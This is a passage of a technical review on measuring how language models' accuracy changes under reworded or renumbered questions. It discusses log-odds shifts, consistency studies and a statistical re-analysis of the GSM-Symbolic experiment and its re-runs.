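Sensitivity is identical in all six rows, yet the drop ranges from half a point to twelve points. Someone who looked only at the drops would call the model fragile on the middle items and robust on the rest. The drop is small when the model solves nearly every item because few items are close enough to failure for a small change to matter, and it is small when the model solves almost none because there are few correct answers to lose.

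The formula applies to a single item, but a benchmark average can combine items with very different success rates. For example, a model might solve each item on one benchmark 50% of the time, while on another it solves half the items 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. It averages 50% on both, but the same half-logit drop on every item lowers the average by 12 points on the first benchmark and by about half a point on the second.

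Guessing raises the minimum score a model can expect on a multiple-choice test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) fitted the curve above to language models' results, along with a version that has a separate slope for each item and another that also has a guessing parameter, and chose the curve above as the simplest. But guessing greatly affects the size of a drop on a four-option test. A model that scores 30% on such a test gets nearly all of its marks by luck, so a half-logit fall in its ability lowers its score by only about two points, compared with about nine on a test where guessing doesn't help. The largest possible drop from the same shift is also smaller with guessing, at about nine points, and occurs near 60% accuracy.

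The single fixed shift is a simplification, since the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiment helped on some items and hurt on others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* allows for this variation by adding a term to the curve for each pairing of model and item, so a model can do unusually badly on particular items whatever its general ability. Unequal shifts still pass through the same curve, so flips should be most common on items the model solves about half the time. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between uncertainty and flips, which suggests that the shifts vary a great deal.

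Some edits spoil questions instead of shifting their difficulty, as the synonyms in Kostić and colleagues' experiment may have done. The drop then keeps growing with starting accuracy instead of shrinking near the top. Plotting drops against starting accuracy is therefore a simple first check on whether an edit has spoiled questions or made them harder, although memorised answers can also produce the rising pattern.

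### Does robustness come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model mostly becomes robust on a task just by mastering it, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The easiest were IMDB (film reviews to label as positive or negative) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and the hardest was GPQA. They tested each example in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, two temperature settings and three noise conditions. The noise conditions left the prompt unchanged, replaced its spaces with another character such as a tab, or added random strings at both ends.

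A model counts as consistent on an example only if all 24 of its answers agree. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with 1.05 extra points of consistency.

Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If the 24 answers to an example disagree, at least one is wrong. A model with 100% accuracy therefore can't be inconsistent, and a model with 99% accuracy can be inconsistent on at most 24% of the examples, with one wrong answer in each.

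Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipated the objection and compared their models with a random baseline, in which a model has the same chance of success on every example and the 24 configurations are independent draws. At 97% accuracy, the chance of getting all 24 right is 0.97 to the power 24, or about 0.48. At 80% accuracy, it is below 0.01. On IMDB, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with 33% to 54% under the baseline.

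This baseline is easy to beat because it treats all examples as equally hard. A model that always labels 90 of the 100 reviews correctly and gets each of the other ten right 70% of the time would also have 97% accuracy. It would be consistent on about 90 reviews, which is well inside the observed range. Beating the baseline may therefore show only that some reviews are harder than others. The detailed results fit this explanation, since most examples were stable and a small group accounted for much of the variation.

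The finding is only partly arithmetic, however, because a model could have given the same wrong answer 24 times on the harder datasets and counted as perfectly consistent. Consistency fell along with accuracy, so models evidently didn't do this often. But the lowest accuracy in the experiment was 34%, so it covers middle and high accuracies but not very low ones.

The same study includes results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy gets close to zero. ToRR defines robustness as one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on an example. On its financial questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47%, and a robustness of 0.59. Models with accuracies between 28% and 38% had lower robustness, from 0.47 to 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness, 0.63, because it answered so few questions correctly that its scores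 had little room to fall.

Despite the general trend, models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94% on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%. A gap of 22 points on 100 examples is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the smaller model's errors fell on twice as many questions. Llama 4 Scout scored only 88% on BoolQ but beat its random baseline by 70 points, which puts its consistency at about 75%, far higher than that of the more accurate gpt-oss-20b.

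These cases are compatible with the 92.4% because accuracy varies mostly between datasets, from an average of 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. The correlation is good evidence that models are more consistent on easy datasets, but a poor guide to which of two similar models is more consistent on one dataset. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that task-specific competence matters more than any general robustness of the model. That fairly describes the whole set, but someone choosing between the two gpt-oss models for a task like BoolQ would still need to measure their consistency.

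Average accuracy wouldn't show the difference either. No setting that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores on any dataset, so the flips must have largely cancelled out.

Their practical advice holds for a model used only on tasks where it scores near the ceiling, since few of its answers there are wrong in any wording. Even so, between 6% and 19% of the IMDB reviews got a different label in at least one configuration, which may be too many for some uses. A high score also doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive. A half-logit shift that lowers its score by three points on an easy benchmark will lower it by twelve on a harder one that it half-solves. The experiment covered only classification tasks, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran no closed models themselves, although the ToRR results include some, such as GPT-4o and Claude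 3.5 Sonnet.

### Harder tasks in robotics and in code

If fragility depends on difficulty, the same change should lower performance more on harder tasks of the same kind. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for a two-armed robot in *ATOM-Bench*. They trained Pi0.5, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on single skills such as putting a blue cube into a basket. They then tested it on tasks it had never been shown that combine several skills, such as picking out the brown dish from several and pouring its beans into a bowl. To test robustness, they took four single-skill tasks and two combined ones and either replaced the white tablecloth with a brown one or paraphrased the instruction.

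Success on the single-skill tasks stayed between 90% and 100% throughout. Success on one composed task fell from 60% to 40% under either change. On the other, it fell from 50% to 40% with the new tablecloth and to 20% with the new wording. Wu and colleagues conclude that composed skills are much more brittle than single skills.

The difference in starting scores alone could produce much of this contrast. Each task had only ten attempts per condition. Under the paraphrase, the two composed tasks together fell from 11 successes in 20 to six, while the four single-skill tasks went from 36 in 40 to 37, as inferred from the averages. If the paraphrase had lowered the log-odds of success by 0.5 in both groups, we would expect eight or nine successes in 20 and about 34 in 40. Chance could explain the gap between those numbers and the observed ones.

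The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the drop as well. Wu and colleagues picked tasks on which Pi0.5 had already done well, though it averaged only 16.7% across the robot's twelve composed tasks. A task that stands out after ten attempts has usually benefited from some luck, so its score would tend to fall in a second round even with the same tablecloth and wording. Repeating the original condition would show how much of the drop is due to this effect.

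Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. Their benchmark, CETBench, tests whether models can tell if two programs always produce the same output. They applied up to five edits to each pair, such as renaming a variable or swapping the branches of a condition, and compared accuracy before and after. The programs solve problems from Codeforces, a competition site that rates problems by difficulty. Oza and colleagues report that the drop in accuracy stays constant from beginners' problems (rated 900) to advanced ones (rated 2200).

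| Model | Accuracy before, rating 900 (%) | Drop (points) | Accuracy before, rating 2200 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 80.6 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.3 | 19.7 | 58.2 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 50.6 | 24.3 | 49.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | −1.5 | 76.2 | −6.9 |

The rating measures how hard a problem is to solve from scratch, which is a different task from comparing two finished programs. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder each had the same accuracy at both ratings before the edits, so the higher-rated items were no harder for them and the curve does not predict a larger drop. Mistral is a better test because its accuracy does fall as the rating rises. A fixed shift would have raised its drop from 20 points to 22, but the observed drop was 18, a mild departure from the curve.

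The drops in the table come mainly from a change in the share of pairs whose right answer is yes, rather than from a reaction to surface form. Half of the edited pairs contain an edit meant to break a program, for example by renaming a variable in one place and not another. If the two programs were equivalent before such an edit, the right answer changes from yes to no. Equivalent pairs make up half of the original set and a quarter of the edited one. DeepSeek-Coder answers yes to almost everything, so its accuracy had to fall from about 50% to about 25%, even if the code had no effect on its answers. When Oza and colleagues gave equivalent and non-equivalent pairs equal weight, DeepSeek-Coder scored 50.6% both before and after the edits.

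Edits that preserve a program's behaviour lowered accuracy much less. At rating 900, on pairs of different programs that solve the same problem, such edits lowered Qwen's accuracy from 78.7% to 76.9%, Mistral's from 90.3% to 86.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.0% to 71.8%. Accuracy fell far more on identical pairs after edits that changed behaviour, with Qwen dropping from 100% to 30.5%. This is a serious failure to notice a changed meaning, but the edit is structural, and a drop that stays constant across ratings shows little about whether harder items make a model more sensitive to form.

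### Comparing drops from different starting scores

Researchers usually compare the drops themselves, a practice that *RIDE* (2025) describes as common in work on robustness. This is reasonable when two models start from similar scores on the same items. When they don't, the curve suggests comparing log-odds, because the shift can be read off directly:

s = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p_new / (1 − p_new)]

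Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and another's from 60% to 52%. The second loses more points, eight compared with five. But the first model's odds of answering correctly fall from 9 to 5.7, a drop of 0.46 in log-odds, while the second's fall from 1.5 to 1.08, a drop of 0.33. Measured in log-odds, the stronger model is more sensitive to the changed questions.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses the same property to compare a model's performance on a question in two languages. Under the one-parameter curve, the question's difficulty cancels out of the difference in log-odds, but only if translation leaves that difficulty unchanged. For a perturbed benchmark, likewise, the log-odds give the size of the shift but not its cause. The same s can come from a variant with longer sums or from a model that is easily confused by layout.

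Reporting losses as a percentage of the starting score makes the comparison worse. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random perturbations lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 6.87% and Gemma 2 2B's by 35.68%, relative to each model's baseline. The same shift produces a larger relative loss in a model that starts lower, as the last column of the first table shows, so this scale makes weak models look fragile even if they are no more sensitive than strong ones.

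Log-odds need a correction when models can get some answers right by guessing. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points from 78.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 9.4 points from 43.5%. These drops are similar in log-odds, at 0.35 and 0.40. If both models could have scored 25% by guessing, rescaling the scores so that 25% counts as zero makes the drops 0.39 and 0.86, and Llama looks more than twice as sensitive. These figures are rough because the scores average six benchmarks with different numbers of answer options, but the comparison depends heavily on the assumed guessing rate.

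It is also better to compute the odds item by item than from a benchmark average. In the earlier example of a benchmark split between 99% and 1% items, the average falls from 50% to about 49.5%. The log-odds of these averages differ by only 0.02, although every item shifted by half a logit. Researchers can measure each item's success rates by running it several times in each version, or they can fit the shift and the item difficulties together, using the methods for estimating difficulty from response data. To study only half-solved items, they should pick the items with one set of runs and measure the drop with another. Otherwise, the kind of luck that may have inflated the robot's starting scores will distort the result.

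Percentage points are still the right unit for practical questions. A hospital that wants to know how many more errors to expect from badly typed notes needs the drop in accuracy on its own notes, and would have to convert a shift in logits back to points before using it. It may also care more about the error rate than the accuracy, since a fall in accuracy of only three points, from 95% to 92%, means 60% more errors.

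Using odds instead of accuracy doesn't make sensitivity measurable on a benchmark that a model has nearly saturated. On 100 items with 95% accuracy, a half-logit drop means about three more wrong answers. If the two versions behave like independent samples, the standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.6 logits, which is larger than the shift itself. At 100% accuracy the odds are infinite, so the shift can't be computed. Measuring sensitivity then requires many more items or harder ones that the model sometimes fails.

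## Changing names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-analyses

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from GSM-Symbolic, the best-known experiment with changed numbers, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The paper drew millions of views online, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The smaller of the two question sets that the experiment compared had 100 items, which limits how precisely it can measure a drop in accuracy. The critique and a later re-run examine whether the drops exceed chance and whether the changed questions simply involved harder arithmetic.

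### The experiment of 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues built their templates from 100 problems picked at random from the GSM8K test set. They gave each number a range and added conditions such as divisibility so that the answers would be whole numbers. A program filled each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants. These form 50 sets of 100 questions, and each set has one variant of every problem. As a check, the researchers read ten variants of each template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models solved.

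GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI. The open-weight models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and a request to think step by step. All models used greedy decoding (temperature zero) except two OpenAI models that didn't allow it.

Scores varied considerably across the 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the 50 scores. Phi-2 fell from 53% on the original problems to an average of 41.4% on the variants, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

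Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. With only the names changed, the original score lay near the centre of the distribution of new scores. With only the numbers changed, scores were lower and varied more, and they fell further when both were changed. The names therefore had some effect and the numbers had a larger one, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as signs that models match each problem to similar ones from training. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so reproducing familiar steps doesn't count.

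But other explanations also predict that new numbers do more harm than new names. A model that had memorised the answer 14 could still give it when Sophie becomes Amina, and would be wrong once the quantities change. So would a model that sets up every problem correctly but adds large numbers less reliably than small ones. The comparison of names with numbers can't tell these cases apart. (The study also includes sets with irrelevant or additional clauses, GSM-NoOp, P1 and P2, which change more than names and numbers.)

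### How far a score on 100 questions moves by chance

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every question. The number of right answers out of 100 follows a binomial distribution, the same as the number of heads from a biased coin, and its variance is

N × p × (1 − p) = 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16

The standard deviation is therefore 4 percentage points. About a third of such scores fall below 76% or above 84%, and the best and worst of 50 scores typically differ by about 18 points. The gaps of 12 and 15 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking are smaller than that. The ICLR Blogposts critique accordingly treats the variation as expected in any solver that sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake or miscopies a number.

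The original score is uncertain for the same reason. If a model gets 87 of 100 problems right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 79% to 92%, which barely includes Gemma 2 9B's average on the variants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance with a method that ignores this uncertainty. Their one-sample t-test compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact. When the variant scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a one-point gap counts as significant. The gap was significant for most of the models they tested this way. In the published version, they concede that the results would not be significant under the critique's assumptions, and say that extensive testing adds little to their main point.

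The critique used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that two groups of answers would differ at least this much if the success rate were the same in both. At the 5% level, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better.

Two of these four results probably come from copying errors in the published table. In five pairs of models, the base version and the version trained further to follow instructions have the same average and standard deviation on the variants. Both versions of Gemma 7B average 25.6%, though the base model scored 50% on the original questions and the tuned model 33%. Both versions of Llama 3 8B average 74.6%, with original scores of 61% for the base model and 74% for the tuned one. If the tuned model's figure was entered in both rows, the base Gemma's drop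 of 24 points and the base Llama's gain of 14 are not real. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) supports this explanation with a new run, in which the base Gemma dropped 0.3 points and the base Llama dropped 7.6.

Several small declines can together be evidence of a real decline even when none is on its own. To avoid counting closely related models several times, the ICLR Blogposts critique took only the largest model from each of seven families. It then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the declines outweigh the increases in number and size. The two-sided p-value was 0.047, or 0.078 with the smallest model from each family. The critique calls this weak evidence of a decline. It may be weaker than the p-values suggest, because all seven models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened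 to be easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants, and the seven declines would not be independent evidence.

### Fifty variants are not fifty new problems

A model that can set up the Sophie problem for one set of toys can usually set it up for another, so its answers within a template tend to agree. If p_t is the model's success rate on template t, and p is the average over all N templates, the variance of the number of right answers in a set is

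Σ p_t(1 − p_t) = N p(1 − p) − Σ (p_t − p)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second grows as the templates differ more in difficulty for the model. A model that always solves 80 templates and never solves the other 20 scores exactly 80% on every set. If it instead had an 80% chance of solving each template, its scores would have the full binomial standard deviation of 4 points.

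Mirzadeh and colleagues' published results allow a rough estimate of where real models lie between these extremes. The last column gives the observed variance divided by the binomial variance. This ratio is the share of the variance that lies within templates, so it is a counterpart of the brittleness score, except that here the arithmetic changes along with the wording.

| Model | Average on variants (%) | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation | Share within templates |
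|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruct | 88.3 | 2.56 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 3.38 | 3.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 79.1 | 2.99 | 4.07 | 0.54 |
| Phi-2 | 41.4 | 3.56 | 4.93 | 0.52 |

With only 50 sets, each share could easily be off by a fifth of its value. Still, every model's spread is smaller than the binomial formula predicts.

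This agreement within templates makes the 5,000 variants less informative than 5,000 unrelated problems would be. To adjust for it, statisticians divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the share of variance between templates. For Gemma 2 9B, ρ is about 0.46, so with 50 variants per template the divisor is 23.5, and the 5,000 answers measure its accuracy on school arithmetic in general about as precisely as answers to 210 unrelated problems would. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a re-run on newer models, used only 1,000 questions from the same 100 templates to save computing. By the same calculation, it lost very little precision, since 1,000 questions at ten per template are equivalent to about 195 unrelated problems.

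The shared templates are an advantage, however, when measuring a drop. The originals and the variants come from the same 100 problems, so differences in difficulty between problems largely cancel. Gemma 2 9B's drop of 7.9 points is 1.9 standard deviations by the binomial formula, but 2.6 by the observed spread of its scores. Fisher's test ignores the pairing, so it is too cautious here. The ICLR Blogposts critique acknowledges that assuming a separate success rate for each template would be more reasonable, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published results by question.

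Mirzadeh and colleagues answered the critique with an argument about individual problems. They say that solving a problem isn't a matter of probability for someone who has understood it. An ideal reasoner gets the same result, right or wrong, on every renamed version of a problem as on the original. Gemma 2 9B's results changed between versions, and neither harder sums nor random decoding can explain this, because the numbers stayed the same and the decoding was greedy. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to the form of a problem, but it would show a lack of reasoning only if reasoners almost never slip. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that this holds for people doing school arithmetic on paper, but they didn't test any schoolchildren on the problems.

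The re-run by Długosz and colleagues shows how far models are from performing consistently when the numbers change too. They counted the templates on which a model got the original and all 50 variants right, or all 51 wrong. Gemma 2 27B met this standard on 56 of the 100 templates, and Gemma 7B on only ten. Even a solver with a 99% chance of getting each version right would get all 51 right only 60% of the time, but Gemma 7B's results are much too uneven for rare slips to explain.

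### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues printed the template about Sophie's toys as their example. The ICLR Blogposts critique compared the template's ranges with the original values and proposed narrower ranges.

| Quantity | Original value | Published range | Critique's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 4 to 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
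| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 | 10 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 4 to 40 |

The published ranges for the total and the answer exclude the original values, so this template can't produce Sophie's problem. Every variant has a three-digit total and a tube of at least 85 bouncy balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions, but they evidently missed these ranges.

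To estimate how much larger numbers reduce accuracy, the critique tested two models on plain additions such as 147 + 562 and fitted a curve to the results. Each extra digit lowered Phi-3.5-mini's log-odds of a right answer by about 0.26. The critique then drew 512 examples from each set of ranges and multiplied the chances of getting the three sums right. With the published ranges, these chances are 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0%, so Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time. With the narrower ranges, the figure is 86.6%, a difference of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures are 98.2% and 99.0%, so larger numbers would hardly affect its accuracy.

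These figures show that the confound is possible, but not that it explains Phi-3.5-mini's drop. They concern one template out of 100, and the other 99 may have better ranges. The model also seems to make fewer arithmetic errors when it writes out a solution than when it does plain additions. With an error rate of about 5% per sum, it would score at most 86.6% on this three-step problem, yet it scored 88% on the original set, where many problems take more steps and the model can also misread the question.

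Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their number ranges, saying that they widened them slightly so that each template would yield 50 valid variants and that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". Their own counts show more three-digit answers in the variants than in GSM8K. But they also found that Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Medium added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. When they extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

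But small differences in the error rate per equation add up over a solution. If a solution contains four equations and any arithmetic error makes the answer wrong, 95.7% of solutions have no such errors at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. Arithmetic would then account for a drop of about 2.3 points in this model. That is less than a third of the 7.9-point drop in the original study, but about two thirds of the 3.4-point drop in the re-run.

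### A mixed model of the drop

Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the open-weight models on the same questions and analysed the answers with a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups of related observations. For each language model it takes the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + u_t + b × variant

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The random intercept u_t lets template t be easier or harder than average for this model. The coefficient b is the change in log-odds from an original to a variant of the same template. It is the same kind of shift as s in the item response curve, but with the opposite sign. For Gemma 2 9B, b is about −0.84, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.43. The random intercepts have a standard deviation of 3.2 logits, so the model's chance of a right answer depends far more on the template than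 on whether the problem is an original or a variant.

Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain b is. They drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, refitted the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing whole templates instead of single answers keeps related answers together. The spread of the 2,000 estimates shows how much b depends on which problems happened to be in the benchmark.

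Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop at the 5% level: Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. An earlier analysis, which fitted the regression once and assumed normally distributed errors, had found significant drops in two more. With 20 tests, about one would be significant by chance. After the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

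A benchmark with 100 original questions is too small to establish Długosz and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is much less common than the original study implied. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The eight significant drops were all 6.9 points or more, and the largest non-significant one was 7.1, so significance mostly depended on whether a drop was large enough to detect with 100 originals. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so the variants could have cut its odds of a correct answer to a seventh or nearly doubled them. Making templates from more of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would narrow that interval, while adding variants of the same templates would barely change it.

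The drops in the new run also differ from the published ones by up to 24 points, although the average difference is close to zero. The duplicated rows account for some of the largest gaps. Długosz and colleagues also suspect that the models changed after 2024, since Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't record which versions they used, and that prompt details such as a trailing space affected the results.

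#### Adding the size of the numbers

Długosz and colleagues checked whether the variants involve harder arithmetic by comparing their whole numbers with those in the originals across all 100 templates. The variants have larger numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.12, which means the share of numbers below some value differs by 12 percentage points. The gap is too large to be chance, and it contradicts the claim that the ranges hardly grew.

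They then gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. Each extra digit adds about one to the load. Sophie's problem has the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62:

1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14

A variant within the published ranges might have 87 blocks, 64 animals, 58 rings and 300 toys:

1.94 + 1.81 + 1.76 + 2.48 = 7.99

When the regression included the load, each extra unit of load multiplied Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a right answer by 0.74. The difference of 2.85 between these two versions would multiply the odds by 0.42. If the model solved Sophie's problem 90% of the time, it would solve the variant, which has the same steps and story, 79% of the time.

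Once the regression allowed for the load, the drop in accuracy with larger numbers was no longer significant for four of the eight models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1). Długosz and colleagues describe this as accounting for the significance of half the cases, which is accurate, but an estimate can lose significance while hardly changing. The load explained about half of the shift in log-odds for Phi-3.5-mini and about 40% for the Mistral model, but only about a fifth for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct. It also explained about a fifth of the shift for Phi-2, which stayed significant because it was so large. For Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B, the load explained almost none of the shift.

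Długosz and colleagues admit that the measure is crude. It ignores fractions, decimals, numbers written as words, and the difference between an easy sum and one with several carries. It also treats numbers the same whether the solution adds or multiplies them, and it rises with the count of numbers in the text, so it partly measures the problem's length. A poor measure of arithmetic load tends to leave some of the arithmetic effect in b. Larger numbers could therefore contribute more than these fractions suggest.

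### Slips, lost quantities and learnt patterns

If arithmetic causes a drop, having a computer do the arithmetic should remove it. Długosz and colleagues tested this and two other explanations by rewriting the eight worked examples in the prompt, which changes how the model sets out its own solution. One version only rewords the examples. A structured version first lists the given quantities and the quantity to find, which should help a model that loses track of what each number refers to. In two code versions, one plain and one structured, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic. The table gives percent accuracy on the original questions and then on the variants for the eight models with significant drops.

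| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Plain code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 | 66 → 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 → 79.4 | 73 → 72.8 | 77 → 76.2 | 81 → 76.6 | 83 → 80.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 | 16 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 | 68 → 67.9 |
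| Mathstral 7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 | 78 → 79.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 | 49 → 49.9 |
| Gemma 7B, instruct | 31 → 22.8 | 24 → 24.6 | 29 → 28.3 | 47 → 40.6 | 43 → 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36 → 27.5 | 26 → 25.7 | 35 → 29.2 | 41 → 43.4 | 47 → 44.1 |

Phi-2 is the clearest case of arithmetic error. Its drop and the effect of number size both persist in all three prose formats and disappear in both code formats. With code, accuracy on the variants rises from about 40% to about 65%, while accuracy on the originals stays between 60% and 66%. Phi-2 could evidently set up most of these problems but then got the arithmetic wrong. Under the original prompt, it also left many questions unanswered, which may have enlarged that drop. This didn't happen with the structured prompt, where the drop was still 17 points.

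Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2B loses track of which number belongs to which object, because its drop in accuracy persists with the reworded prompt and disappears with the structured one. The scores support this explanation less well than the significance tests do. If listing the quantities had helped, accuracy should have risen on both originals and variants. Compared with the reworded prompt, it rose by 3.6 points on the variants but fell by nine on the originals. The drop also disappeared with code. Gemma 2B solves only 12 to 21 of the 100 originals, too few to show much about why its accuracy drops.

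For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation they found was patterns learnt from the training data, since the drop was significant only with the original prompt and the size of the numbers didn't explain it. Mathstral's results partly fit this explanation. Its score on the original questions was highest, 82%, with the original prompt and fell to between 73% and 78% with the others, as one would expect if the familiar format had triggered remembered solutions. Gemma 2 9B's results don't fit it. Its score on the original questions stayed between 67% and 72%, and the gap closed with the structured prompt because its score on the variants rose by ten points. With the reworded prompt, its drop was not significant but was still 5.5 points, with an odds ratio of 0.50, close to the 0.43 under the original prompt.

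Llama 3 8B had trouble with the two alternative prose formats for answers. Its accuracy on the original questions fell to 21% in one and 16% in the other, and many of its replies were empty. Długosz and colleagues compare this to dual-task interference in psychology, where people do worse at two tasks when they attempt both at once. Because the model solved so few of the original questions, the small drops in these two columns are no evidence of robustness.

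The remaining three models don't match a single profile. Mistral 7B Instruct's answer to a variant of Sophie's problem shows why a profile can be hard to assign. In the variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the balls bring the total to 238. The model added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and responded that the problem contained an error. A calculator would have corrected the addition but not the subtraction, where the mistake is about what the numbers mean.

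The table also has a selection effect, like the one in the robot experiment. Długosz and colleagues chose these eight models for their large drops with the original prompt, so the drops would tend to shrink in any new format. The average drop was 9.2 points with the original prompt, 4.0 with the reworded one and 3.2 with the structured one. With the two code formats, it was −0.4 and 1.3 points. The selection can't explain why the drops are smaller with code than with the new prose formats, but most of that difference comes from Phi-2. Without it, the average drop is about 1.2 points with either structured format.

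Długosz and colleagues call their profiles hypotheses because they inferred them from the models' answers, without examining their internal workings. They can't rule out that some models are simply very sensitive to prompt format. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is more recent than the original study, so the profiles may not apply to stronger models. The re-run left out the four OpenAI models from the 2024 experiment. Those models had lost at most 3.3 points from original scores of 93% to 96%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance with 100 original problems.

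## Added clauses and altered answer options: when the variant asks something else

When researchers add a clause to a problem, remove a fact or rewrite the answer options, they usually assume that they still know the correct answer and that finding it takes the same skill. Either assumption can fail. Some readers would leave out the chipped rings in Sophie's problem and reach a different answer. If an edit deletes the number of rings, no numerical answer is correct, and the solver should point out that the information is missing. An edit can also remove a cue that any solver would use, such as the correct answer in a list of options.

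### Clauses that look relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to their GSM-Symbolic templates and called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

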